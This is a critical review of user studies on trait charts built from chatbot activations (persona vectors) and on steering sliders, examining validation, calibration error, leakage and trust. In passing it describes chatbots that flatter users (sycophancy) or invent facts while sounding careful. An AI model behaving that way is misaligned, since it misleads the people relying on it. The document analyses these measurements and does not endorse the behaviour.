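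The program scores a new chatbot from the activation at the last token of its system prompt. Shorter prompts scored higher than longer ones with the same content, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but the method they describe uses only the last token.

The researchers dealt with the problem by varying the length of the extreme prompts that set the ends of the scale. Each trait had 50 of these prompts, ranging from one to five sentences. Length still affects a user's own score, so a designer who writes a long, careful prompt will tend to see lower percentages than one who makes the same request in a single sentence.

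The chart is a circle with 16 wedges, one for each end of the eight traits, and a longer wedge means a higher score. An inner ring marks desirable traits in green, harmful ones in red and neutral ones in grey. Pointing at a wedge shows a definition and a percentage. "Sycophantic" and "honest" are the two directions of one vector, so at least one of them always scores zero.

That design assumes that a trait and its opposite lie on one straight line, which may not be true. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), a model played economic games with instructions to be altruistic, with instructions to be selfish, or with none. Altruistic instructions raised its score on an altruism vector, but selfish ones left the score about where it was without instructions. Either the model was selfish by default, or the vector measures altruism but its reverse doesn't measure selfishness. If the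 second explanation also applies to sycophancy, a long "honest" wedge could simply mean that the prompt doesn't ask for flattery.

### How closely the scores followed the prompts

The validation with Claude Haiku's graded prompts used only 25 prompts per trait, five at each level. A prompt's level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only 56% to 57% for encouragement and sycophancy, and even less for hallucination. Sycophancy and hallucination are two of the three safety traits.

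Even these figures probably overstate the fit slightly. The researchers chose the layer with the best average fit on these prompts, then reported the fit on the same prompts. Haiku wrote both the test prompts and the opposed prompts used to build the vectors, so the two sets may share vocabulary. A real designer might instead write "talk to me the way my grandmother would", which implies several traits without naming any.

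A more basic limit is that the validation used no replies from the chatbot. It compared the scores of system prompts with the trait levels Haiku had been asked to express in them. A good fit therefore means that the vector's scores distinguish a prompt requesting strong empathy from one requesting a little. The validation did not test whether the resulting chatbots differ by the same amount.

### What 80 people expected

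Karny and colleagues recruited 80 adults in the United States through Prolific, with an average age of 42. Each wrote a system prompt of at least 100 characters for a companion chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. Before seeing any chart or talking to the chatbot, they rated what they expected on each of the eight traits, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the trait at one end and its opposite at the other. The researchers converted each rating into a guess for the trait and a guess for its opposite, then compared these with the chart's scores.

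The guesses differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 trait ends. The sixteenth, "toxic", scored zero for everyone, so the researchers left it out. The table gives each gap as Cohen's d, the average difference between guess and score divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive number means people guessed higher than the score.

| Trait | Fit to Haiku's prompts (R²) | Gap at one end | Gap at the other end |
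|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.73–0.90 | empathetic: +0.74 | unempathetic: not significant |
| Sociality | 0.73–0.90 | social: not significant | antisocial: +0.23 |
| Funniness | 0.73–0.90 | funny: +1.04 | serious: −1.82 |
| Formality | 0.73–0.90 | formal: −0.35 | casual: +1.06 |
| Toxicity | 0.73–0.90 | toxic: left out | respectful: −0.29 |
| Encouragement | 0.56–0.57 | encouraging: +1.19 | discouraging: not significant |
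| Sycophancy | 0.56–0.57 | sycophantic: −0.42 | honest: +1.06 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 | hallucinatory: not significant | truthful: +0.98 |

(For "respectful", the paper prints −0.169, the same value as for "discouraging", but its own t value implies −0.29.)

The 15 comparisons rest on only eight ratings per person, so they aren't 15 separate findings. Someone who expects more honesty than the chart shows will usually also expect less sycophancy, because both guesses come from the same mark on the same scale. Funniness, formality and sycophancy each count twice among the 11 significant gaps. But each of the eight traits has at least one significant gap, and most are too large to be due to chance. A strict correction for 15 tests would remove only "antisocial" and "respectful".

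Karny and colleagues conclude that people are too optimistic, expecting more of the good traits and less of the bad ones than the chart showed. The results fit this fairly well for the good traits, since people expected too much empathy, encouragement, honesty and truthfulness. Among the bad traits, people expected too little only of sycophancy. They expected slightly too much antisocial behaviour, and their guesses for the other three were about right on average.

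The guesses also correlated positively with the scores for all 15 trait ends. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot had usually written a prompt that scored higher for empathy. The guesses were fairly good predictions of which prompts would score higher, but much worse predictions of the scores themselves.

### Whether the people or the labels were wrong

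The paper treats the vector's scores as the truth, calling them "actual" activations and "ground truth", so in all these results "misjudged" means only that a guess differed from the score. Nobody independently rated how empathetic or sycophantic the chatbots were, although the researchers had saved every conversation. If a designer expected honesty and the chart showed little of it, the designer may have been wrong about the chatbot, or "honest" may have been the wrong label for the vector.

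A designer's guess and her prompt's score also have no common unit. Suppose her rating converts to 0.7 and her prompt scores 0.4, so she counts as having overestimated. The 0.4 is a fraction of the highest score among Haiku's extreme prompts. If that highest score had been half as large, the same prompt would have scored 0.8 and she would count as having underestimated, even though neither the chatbot nor her expectation had changed. The correlations hardly depend on where the scale ends, so they are the more reliable result.

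Karny and colleagues note that a scale from 0 to 10 with opposite traits at its ends leaves only five steps for each trait, so moving a rating by one step changes the converted guess by 0.2. They think this may have made the guesses more extreme than people intended, and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests. They propose a separate scale from 0 to 10 for each trait. The coarse scale could explain some of the overestimates, but not why people expected so much less seriousness than the chart showed.

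The mismatch for "serious" may come from different readings of the word. The vector contrasts funny replies with their opposite, so a prompt for a warm companion that doesn't joke could score as highly serious. A designer who takes "serious" to mean stern might give the same chatbot a low rating. The score and the rating would then both be accurate, but for different meanings of the word, as with the film fans who disagreed about "funny". The study didn't ask people what they took the words to mean, so its results don't distinguish this from a real mistake.

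The researchers consider the scores accurate enough for the study because, in validation, the scores rose with the requested level for all eight traits. They attribute the weak result for hallucination to the complexity of the behaviour and to refusals, which left fewer examples to build the vector from. They also concede that GPT-4.1-mini's ratings may not fully match human judgement.

The validation is reasonable evidence that the vectors contain information about the traits. But the fit would be just as good if every score were half as large, so it can't show that a score of 0.7 means the same amount of empathy as a guess of 0.7, which the comparison with people's guesses requires. The validation therefore supports the correlations but not the 11 gaps between scores and guesses.

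It also assumes that a chatbot behaves as its prompt requests. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that giving language models a persona clearly changed how they described themselves on questionnaires, but didn't consistently change what they did in tests of sycophancy and risk-taking. The small Llama model may be a particularly bad case. The same team chose a larger model for its follow-up, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), because the small one had behaved inconsistently in conversation.

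### Sounding like a trait and acting on it

Experiments with other trait vectors show why the missing check on behaviour matters. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering with vectors for traits such as "outgoing" changed a model's scores on a standard personality questionnaire almost in proportion to the steering strength. But a questionnaire measures only how a model describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues tested both self-description and behaviour, using vectors for risk-taking in four open models. The behaviour test was two games in which the models could keep going for a larger reward or stop before losing it.

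Five of their methods built a vector from descriptions of a risk-taking person or a broader personality profile, and one was a simplified version of the persona-vector method. None of the 40 combinations of these methods with four models and two games changed behaviour clearly more than random vectors did. On the questionnaires, 31 of 40 had a clearly larger effect than random vectors. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games had large effects on behaviour but weak ones on self-description.

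The vector from the simplified method didn't fit its label well either. Its "risk-seeking" examples read as careless and unplanned, but steering with it raised the models' self-rated conscientiousness along with every other personality trait. It seems to have made the models more likely to agree with statements about themselves in general. The researchers had skipped the judge's filter and reused one set of questions for every trait, so the full method might do better.

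Sun and Zhang found that their altruism vector changed both what the model wrote and what it did. When the model had $100 to share with another player, steering raised its average gift from $15 to as much as $55. But with a forgiveness vector, a model judge rated the replies as more forgiving while the model's choices in several games became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding trust but then sent only about $30.

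These experiments mostly concern steering, whereas the chart only shows a score, so they don't show that its scores are wrong. For some of its labels, the difference between how a reply sounds and what it does hardly matters. A reply that sounds formal is formal, and much the same is true of "funny". The difference matters for sycophancy and hallucination, because a chatbot can sound frank while giving in to the user, or sound careful while inventing a fact. Designers most need a warning about these two traits, but their scores had some of the weakest fits.

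A direct check would have people read the conversations and rate the chatbot, then test whether the score or the designer's guess is closer to their ratings. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) made a comparable check using characters' dialogue. It computed a trait profile for each of 256 characters from a model's activations and compared it with people's ratings of the same character. The median correlation was 0.33, so the vectors captured some of what people recognise in a character, but too little to settle a disagreement with a person about any one character. The raters may have known more about the characters than the model could learn from the lines it received, which would lower the agreement.

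People tend to lose the distinction between score and behaviour when they retell the result. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn says that people "incorrectly predicted its personality" on 11 of 15 traits. The paper's abstract did become more cautious about the method. The preprint used the scores to "predict chatbot behaviors", while the conference version by Karny and colleagues used them to "quantify a chatbot's personality".

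### What changed when people saw the chart

After making their guesses, 42 of the 80 participants could generate the chart for their prompt. The other 38 saw a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could return to the prompt at any time, although changing it erased the conversation.

The chart had no detectable effect on what people made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and sent about as many messages. The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. Both groups were about equally satisfied with their characters, at 6.21 and 5.97 out of 7, and equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

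With groups this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller benefits. The task also left little room for improvement because, as Karny and colleagues point out, most reasonable prompts for an emotional-support chatbot will produce something acceptable. Zeng, Emami and Choi's results support this explanation, since the two larger models they tested expressed empathy strongly without steering. A designer who starts with an empathetic model and sees a long "empathetic" wedge has no reason to edit the prompt.

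Some participants did want to make changes but had difficulty. One found that changing the prompt altered the character more than expected, which made small adjustments hard. The chart shows a prompt's trait scores but not which words produced them. The researchers suggest highlighting the phrases that influence a score and reminding people to think about the consequences of their prompt. People in both groups also said ten minutes was too short.

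The study couldn't show whether the chart makes people's expectations more accurate, which is the most important question about legibility. Participants all guessed the traits before seeing the chart and didn't guess again afterwards. The later questions measured only how well people thought they could predict the chatbot, and that confidence can stay the same while their accuracy rises or falls.

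### More trust, but no better predictions

People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. At the end, they also trusted their chatbot more than the other group did, averaging 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 (p = 0.042, d = 0.46). Karny and colleagues present this as an effect of the chart, but the evidence for this is weak.

The group that would see the chart already trusted the chatbot somewhat more. That difference wasn't significant, but the reported t value corresponds to a d of 0.29, well over half the final gap. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much each person's trust changed (p = 0.437). Of ten comparisons of the survey answers, only the one for trust at the end was significant. If none of the ten differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰,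 or about 40%. This is only a rough guide, because three of the ten were checks made before the chart appeared and the answers overlap.

If the chart raised trust, Karny and colleagues see that as a benefit, because people had watched their prompt turn into a measurement and hadn't become overconfident about predicting the chatbot. They argue that transparency can support informed consent even without giving people control, but this argument holds only if the measurement is right. A chart with randomly shuffled scores would look equally scientific and might raise trust just as much. Comparing the two would show whether the information in the chart mattered.

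Explanations can also increase undeserved trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged whether an AI system's answers were correct when they had no way to check them. Showing them the system's reasoning, or an explanation written after the answer, significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Those explanations were written arguments, which may persuade in ways that a chart doesn't, but the designers also couldn't check what they saw.

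A useful chart would raise trust in chatbots that deserve it and lower trust in the others, so average trust is a poor measure of whether the chart works. The paper doesn't report whether people trusted their chatbot less when the chart showed more sycophancy. One participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise them, and then received false information from it. The chart may have been right in that case, and trusting the chatbot less would have been appropriate.

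## Trait charts during a conversation: the 246-person trial

A chart computed from the system prompt stays the same however the conversation goes. Karny and colleagues therefore built a second version that updates while people chat, and tested it on 246 people. They also had people rate the chatbot again after seeing the chart, which they had not done in their 80-person study.

### A larger model and a moving chart

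The new chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family as the first study's. The researchers kept empathy, sycophancy and toxicity from the original eight traits and added three: romantic versus platonic, robotic versus human-like, and sophisticated versus simplistic. They dropped hallucination, which had the worst-fitting vector.

The researchers built the vectors much as before, but the first ones for toxicity and sycophancy fitted badly because the model often refused to misbehave and the model judge misclassified some replies. Generating five replies to each question instead of one, and using a stronger judge, solved both problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote 100 system prompts per trait, spread over ten levels of intensity. The level explained 90% to 95% of the variation in scores, depending on the trait, compared with no more than 57% for sycophancy in the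 80-person study. As before, the researchers picked the layer that best fitted these same prompts, so the figures slightly overstate the fit.

The circular chart is to the left of the chat. After every user message, the program recomputes the scores from the whole conversation and redraws the chart. A drift panel below the chart tracks one trait at a time, showing each turn as a dot on a scale between the trait and its opposite. Selecting an earlier turn restores its chart and scrolls the chat to the matching message. The trait that has changed most since the previous turn pulses on the chart, and a notice in the chat labels it a "Behavioral Swing".

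To check that a conversation could change the scores, which run from −1 to 1, the researchers had Claude write messages designed to bring out each end of each trait. With one of the trial's two system prompts, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while one designed to bring out its opposite lowered it by only 0.12. The sycophancy score rose by only 0.06.

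### Two sessions and three groups

Everyone took part in two sessions, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot's system prompt defined a formal, compliant assistant, and the other's defined a bold, independent character willing to play any role. The researchers balanced which chatbot people used first.

In each session, participants read the system prompt one sentence at a time and rated the six traits from −10 to +10. They then chatted freely for ten minutes and rated the traits again. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no chart, 85 to a fixed chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 to the live chart with its drift panel. People without a chart saw a list of the traits with definitions.

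All three groups had the same practice and vocabulary, so neither can explain a difference between the groups. The first session also measures how well each person did without help, which makes the comparison in the second session more precise.

### How the researchers measured error

Karny and colleagues call their main outcome calibration error. They divide each rating by 10, so that ratings and scores both run from −1 to 1, and then calculate

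error = √[ (1/6) × sum over the six traits of (rating − score)² ].

Someone who is off by 0.3 on five traits and by 0.9 on the sixth has an error of √[(5 × 0.09 + 0.81)/6], or about 0.46. The plain average of the six gaps is 0.40. The error is larger because squaring gives the one big miss extra weight.

A trait has many scores during a conversation, so the researchers used three standards: the starting score (computed from the system prompt alone), the final score, and the average over all turns. They consider the average the best match for the second rating, because people were judging the whole conversation. In the table, the two middle columns give the average error in the first session, when nobody had a chart. The last two columns give the differences between groups in the second session as Cohen's d, where a negative number means a smaller error.

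| Rating and standard | Error, assistant | Error, role-player | Any chart against none | Live chart against fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, starting score | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.49 | not significant |
| After the chat, starting score | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.34 | not significant |
| After the chat, final score | 0.70 | 0.73 | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat, average score | 0.64 | 0.69 | −0.36 | −0.32 |

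### More agreement with the scores

Without a chart, people's ratings were further from the starting score after they talked to the chatbot. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. This comparison penalizes anyone who noticed a change during the chat, because the starting score dates from before it began. But the error was about as large against the average score, at 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-player.

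Karny and colleagues conclude that talking to a chatbot doesn't help people form an accurate picture of it. It is also possible that people formed a reasonable picture of the replies in ten minutes and that the scores measure something else. People should normally learn more about a chatbot's manner from talking to it for ten minutes than from reading its instructions.

Seeing either chart reduced the error on all four measures. A d of −0.36 is a modest effect. If the errors follow bell curves, a random person with a chart would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. The live chart beat the fixed one only when error was measured against the average score (p = 0.037). On that measure, the charts helped mainly with the role-player, which people had found harder to rate.

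The researchers suggest that the role-player was harder because its behaviour is more volatile. In their simulation, a single message changed its scores by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.23 for the assistant. That difference is statistically significant but seems too small to explain much.

The trial was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. This matters most for the comparison of the two charts. Karny and colleagues say they needed no correction for multiple tests because they had planned two separate questions, whether any chart helps and whether the live one helps more. But they tested each question on four measures, and a strict correction for four tests would require p values below 0.0125. The benefit of having any chart meets that threshold on three of the four measures, including the main one (p = 0.008). The advantage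 of the live chart does not meet it, even after adjusting for people's results in the first session (p = 0.018).

The emphasis of the abstract also changed between versions of the paper. The first version, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), gave the full range of effects, from −0.34 to −0.49, while the later one gives only −0.36. This figure is more cautious, and the argument for using the average score is reasonable, but a published plan would have shown whether the researchers chose that score before they saw the results.

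People with the live chart reported looking at it more often, and relying on it more when rating, than people with the fixed chart. They gave the drift panel 4.96 out of 7 for helpfulness. The fixed chart scored slightly higher for clarity, and the two were about equally practical to use.

### Confidence without a chart

Before the first session and after the second, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they could predict a chatbot's behaviour and how much they trusted it. In the group that never saw a chart, participants' confidence in their predictions rose by 0.41 points (p = 0.046) and their trust by 0.27 (p = 0.014). Neither rose significantly in the groups that saw charts. Karny and colleagues interpret this to mean that the charts tempered overconfidence, since participants without them became more confident but not more accurate.

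The evidence for this is thin. A significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another don't show that the groups differ, which would require comparing the sizes of the two changes. If chart users' confidence had risen by 0.3 points and narrowly missed significance, the results would have been described the same way, even though the groups would have been nearly alike.

Calling the extra confidence "overconfidence" also assumes that the scores are right. Participants had spent twenty minutes talking to two chatbots, so some of their new confidence may have been justified. Trust rose only among people who had no chart, which is hard to reconcile with the 80-person study, where people who saw the chart ended up trusting their chatbot more than the others did.

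### Marked against what they saw

The chart users may have made smaller errors because they could see the scores the researchers marked them against. For the rating before the chat, the chart of starting scores was beside the rating form, and the researchers measured error as the distance from those scores. The charts had their largest effect on this rating. A participant could have done well by copying the chart without reading the system prompt.

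People with and without a chart may have answered different questions in the second rating. The form opened inside the chat page and asked them to "rate the activation level" of each trait, and the chart's labels gave a percentage of activation. Those with a chart could reasonably take this as a request to report what it showed, while those without one would probably rate how the chatbot had come across.

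Suppose two people spend a day in a room and then estimate its average temperature, but only one of them looks at a thermometer during the day. That person's estimate will be closer to the thermometer's average, even if the thermometer reads five degrees too high. The experiment would show that people can read thermometers, which is worth knowing about a new display, but not that the display improved anyone's sense of how warm the room was.

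Karny and colleagues reply that estimating the average over a conversation took more than reading a number off the chart. No chart displayed the average score, so people with the live chart had to combine what they had seen over many turns. They are right about what was on the screen, but their reply covers only one of the four measures, and not the one with the largest effect. Even that measure doesn't require any understanding of the chatbot. If the drift panel shows dots at −0.3, −0.5 and −0.4, anyone can see that the average is around −0.4 without reading anything the chatbot wrote.

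Better support for the researchers comes from a result they present as a limit on the chart's benefits. They also measured sign accuracy, the share of traits for which a person's second rating fell on the same side of zero as the final score. In the first session it was about 52%, barely above chance, and the charts did not improve it (p = 0.67). Most people with the live chart evidently didn't copy it, because it showed them which side of zero each score fell on, and simply copying it should have brought their sign accuracy close to 100%.

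It is unclear what participants learned from the charts. If the charts had helped them understand the chatbot, we would expect them to get better at telling whether it leaned towards honesty or sycophancy. The charts may simply have taught people to give less extreme ratings. If the score for respect is 0.3, someone who rates the chatbot 0.9 misses by 0.6. After seeing a few short wedges on a chart, they might choose 0.5 and miss by only 0.2, without changing the sign of their rating. If all six scores were 0.4 above or below zero, a participant who left every slider in the middle would have an error of 0.4, much better than the average of 0.6 to 0.7. Adding a group told only that most scores are moderate would show how much of the improvement comes from less extreme ratings.

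In the MIT Media Lab interview, Pataranutaporn says that people with the live display become "significantly better at recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior". The trial didn't test that directly. Participants rated the chatbot before and after a conversation, but nobody asked them when it had changed or in which direction.

### The same problem in other tests of explanations

Researchers who test explanations have met this difficulty before. They often measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output, but this test fails when the explanation reveals the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes sorting the cases by whether an observer could predict the output from the explanation alone, measuring how much the explanation helps in each group, and giving the two groups equal weight. If an explanation raises accuracy by 35 percentage points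 in the 90% of cases where it reveals the output, and by 2 points in the others, the ordinary average gain is 31.7 points and the corrected gain is 18.5.

That correction couldn't be applied to the trial's first rating because all six starting scores were on the chart, so there are no cases without leakage to compare.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, show how badly leakage can distort a comparison. They had language models, rather than people, predict the answers of text classifiers whose class names they had replaced with labels such as "Class_0". They then added a sham explanation that only revealed the class names, for example by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every real concept-based method in the test, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a similar sham in any such test.

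A sham trait chart could show shuffled scores, a control that could also have tested the effect on trust in the 80-person study. If the researchers graded people's answers against the shuffled scores and the error fell as much as with the real ones, the improvement would have nothing to do with what the labels mean.

The trial also differed from the tests by Poché and colleagues in that its participants rated the same conversation whose scores they had been watching. In those tests, the models could study explanations of some examples, but then had to make predictions about new texts without explanations.

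### A kind chatbot with a low score for empathy

One participant, P224, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, +1.0. The score averaged −0.38 over the conversation, which the chart would label unempathetic. The gap is 1.38. Even if P224 had rated the other five traits perfectly, the error would have been

√(1.38² / 6) = 1.38/√6 ≈ 0.56.

A single disagreement about one word can therefore produce an error almost as large as the average for people without a chart. P224 could have avoided this error by rating the chatbot −0.4, which would have meant calling it cold after finding it kind.

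As in the 80-person study, the researchers treat the scores as correct, so the calculation counts P224 as wrong. The paper's check with human raters doesn't establish whether P224 was wrong. Three people rated how strongly 60 system prompts expressed a trait, and the researchers compared these ratings with the levels that Claude had been asked to write. This tests whether Claude's prompts express the trait at the intended levels. The fit of 90% to 95% then connects the prompts to the scores. Neither step involves a person reading a chatbot's reply and judging whether it is empathetic, which is what P224 did.

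P224 may have meant something different by "empathetic" than the vector measures, but the gap could have other causes. One is the position of zero. It need not be halfway between the empathetic and unempathetic examples, and rescaling the scores doesn't move it. If the halfway point for empathy were at −0.5 on the chart's scale, a score of −0.38 would be on the empathetic side, and the chart's label would be wrong. A misplaced zero could also help explain why people agreed with the scores about direction only 52% of the time, since it seems unlikely that they were that bad at telling whether a chatbot had been respectful or toxic.

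The score may also depend heavily on what the user has just written. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied a related vector, which runs from a model's usual assistant manner towards the other characters it can play. The drift panel was partly modelled on an online demonstration of this work. In simulated conversations with three open models, the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along the vector, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depended more on the latest message than on its previous position.

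If the empathy score works similarly, it will be high when a user describes a loss and low when the same user asks about football, even if the chatbot responds kindly to both. The simulation before the trial suggests this, since the score jumped after messages designed to bring out empathy but barely fell after messages designed to do the opposite. In that case, P224's chatbot could have been kind throughout and still averaged −0.38 because the conversation seldom called for comfort, and the drift panel would partly show when the user changed the subject.

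Such scores can still be informative. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on their vector in one turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often it gave harmful answers in the next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings of emotion vectors just before a reply predict their readings during it. The readings respond to meaning as well as wording. They changed when the researchers changed only the Tylenol dose a user claimed to have taken, from a safe one to a dangerous one.

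But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that factors unrelated to emotion could affect their vectors, so they removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text to reduce this effect. The vectors reflected whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, not the assistant's own state over time. For example, prompts about a threat to the user raised the reading for "afraid". A reading can therefore be informative about a conversation without measuring how empathetic the chatbot's replies seem to the user.

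### How to find out who was right

The most direct test would be to have independent readers rate the conversations without knowing the scores or whether the participant had a chart. Each transcript would need several readers, because individual readers often disagreed about emotion in the study by Diallo and colleagues. Suppose the readers' average for empathy in P224's conversation were +0.8. The participant would then have been off by 0.2 and the score by 1.18. If the average were −0.4, the score would have been nearly right, and P224 could have learned of a real misjudgement from the chart.

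To settle whether the charts informed or misled people, the researchers could recalculate everyone's error using the same readers' ratings in place of the scores. If the chart users were still more accurate than the people without charts, they would have learned something about the chatbot from the charts. If their estimates were closer to the scores but further from the readers' ratings than those of the people without charts, the charts would have misled them.

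Readers would be less reliable judges of sycophancy, because they can mistake flattery for warmth and a transcript doesn't show what the chatbot would have told someone with the opposite opinion. For that trait, the researchers could have users state something false, count how often the chatbot agrees, and check whether a high sycophancy score predicts agreement.

A test of legibility would also have to test participants without the chart or its scores. After a session with the live display, they could read a new system prompt and a few user messages, then choose which of two replies the chatbot had given. The correct answer would be the reply it actually gave, so the result wouldn't depend on how anyone defines empathy or where the chart's zero point is set.

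## Steering with sliders compared with steering by prompt

Someone who moves a slider can see how the text changes, which makes a control easier to check than a chart. But anyone can also steer a model by typing "make it more formal", which needs no special equipment. Two 2026 user studies compared an ordinary chat window with sliders that steer a model's activations. Bo and colleagues tested 14 people using sliders with labels that designers had chosen in advance. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 people sliders that software had discovered and named for the text they were working on.

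### Labels chosen in advance

To make the slider from "budget" to "luxury", Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 replies for each kind of customer. They took the concept vectors from linear classifiers, at the layers where the classifiers best separated the two sets of replies. Lists of synonyms had worked less well as examples because they don't look like a chatbot's replies, and real Yelp reviews were too noisy.

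Four other dimensions ran from touristy to hipster, from children to adults, from evening to morning and from Asian to American food. A slider's label has to describe a single scale, but cuisines don't lie on one, so a user who wants Mexican food has nowhere to set the food slider.

The researchers first tested the vectors on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 30 real questions, such as what to do on a five-day trip to Thailand, at a range of steering strengths. A separate program turned the answers and several hundred Yelp reviews of cheap and expensive places into lists of numbers that reflect meaning. The researchers then calculated

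effect = cos(answer, average luxury review) − cos(answer, average budget review),

where cos is the cosine similarity. An answer with a similarity of 0.5 to the luxury reviews and 0.3 to the budget reviews has an effect of 0.2. This standard comes from text that people wrote, but it suits some questions better than others, since advice on tents can only loosely resemble a restaurant review.

The effect of steering rose almost in proportion to its strength within a limited range. Beyond that range the text began to degenerate, and the usable strength for two of the five models was only a third of that for the others. The researchers also added typed preferences to the questions. Typed preferences about cost significantly changed the answers of only one steered model, Gemma-2-9B, so the researchers chose it for the user study. They wanted the slider to set a person's usual range and the prompt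 to move within it. For example, someone on a tight budget who asks for a treat should get the best affordable restaurant, not one with a Michelin star.

### How well the replies matched people's preferences

Participants used four versions of the chatbot to choose gifts, plan a trip, find restaurants and pick recipes, with a different version for each task. One had a slider that set the steering strength from −100 to 100. Another set the strength before the chat by showing two replies generated at different strengths and asking which was better, then repeated this two or three times with strengths closer to the preferred one. A third learned preferences in the background during the chat. For example, if a user complained that the gifts were too expensive, it shifted the strength towards "budget" and displayed the new percentage. The plain version had no steering, but participants could type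 any preferences they had.

Before starting, participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. The table shows how strongly the text correlated with the steering strength and with those ratings.

| Version | Text and steering strength | Text and user's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Background learning | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Prompting only | no steering | 0.11 |

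The text matched people's preferences best in the calibration row, even though the steering strength there had no visible relation to the text. Bo and colleagues explain that people overrode a bad calibration by typing. One participant's calibration ended at 75% "budget", and they then repeatedly asked for more luxurious things, such as "reputable or designer options". The best result in the table is therefore partly due to prompting.

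The evidence that steering beat prompting is also weaker than it appears from the p values. The analysis counts each reply as a separate data point, although replies in the same conversation depend on each other. With one data point for each of the 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 would have a p value of about 0.10, and the difference between 0.46 and 0.11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers call their prompting baseline relatively weak because it offered no help with describing preferences. Participants wrote an average of only 59 characters per message in the plain version and 49 with the slider.

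Ratings of satisfaction, control and willingness to use the chatbot again didn't differ significantly between versions, but participants expected the three steered versions to remember their preferences better than the fourth. All 14 participants chose a steered version as their favourite, with six choosing the slider, five background learning and three calibration. Random choices would also have favoured steering, since three of the four versions used it, but the chance of all 14 people choosing a steered version would have been about 2%.

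The interviews help explain why the average ratings were so similar. Several people liked the slider because it gave them control, and one compared it to drawing a box around the options they wanted to explore. Others preferred to let the chatbot work out what they wanted, but people also wanted to be able to correct what the chatbot had learned. Some found the percentage on the screen informative, one said "it felt judgy", and another ignored it.

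One participant objected to the labels because using a slider means picking "a word that you and the AI are defining differently". Calibration avoids this problem by asking people to compare replies. Of the 14 participants, 12 (86%) first set the slider to the side that matched their own earlier rating. The other two may have read the labels differently, or wanted something else for that task.

### Labels that follow from the drafts

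The system built by Mallavarapu and Gu finds the vectors first and names them afterwards:

1. The language model Qwen3.5-4B writes 30 different drafts in response to the user's prompt.
2. The program averages each draft's activations at layer 21 into a single list of numbers.
3. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these lists differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on up to three.
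4. A second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compares drafts from the two ends of each direction, writes a label of one or two words, and decides which end has more of that quality.
5. The program removes labels that look like duplicates and turns the remaining directions into sliders.

Suppose each list has only two numbers and that, after subtracting the average, four drafts lie at (4, 3), (−4, −3), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The drafts score 5, −5, 0 and 0 along the direction (0.8, 0.6), and 0, 0, 1 and −1 along the direction at right angles to it. The squared scores add up to 50 for the first direction and 2 for the second, so the first accounts for 50/52, or 96%, of the variation. The screen shows a tag for this share beside the label, with sample text from each end. The share measures how much the drafts differ in that direction, but not whether the label is right.

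When a user moves a slider, the model writes a new draft while the program adds the vector. At either end of the slider, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activation it changes. The researchers chose this limit by reading drafts from trial runs to check whether they were still fluent.

In an earlier test of the same discovery method, the researchers asked eight people what they wanted to change about texts written for 20 prompts. Of the top two directions for each prompt, 73% matched a request. But those directions covered 44% of the requested qualities, and the most that two sliders per text could have covered was 52%. A user can therefore expect most of the sliders to be relevant but many useful ones to be missing.

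### Less effort for the same perceived success

The 16 participants revised five drafts with sliders and five with typed instructions, using the same model. Everyone got the same four prompts, such as describing a night market or asking colleagues to help fix a crash, and chose a fifth themselves. In the slider condition they could use only the sliders, though the full system also allows typed instructions. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

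| Measure | Typed instructions | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
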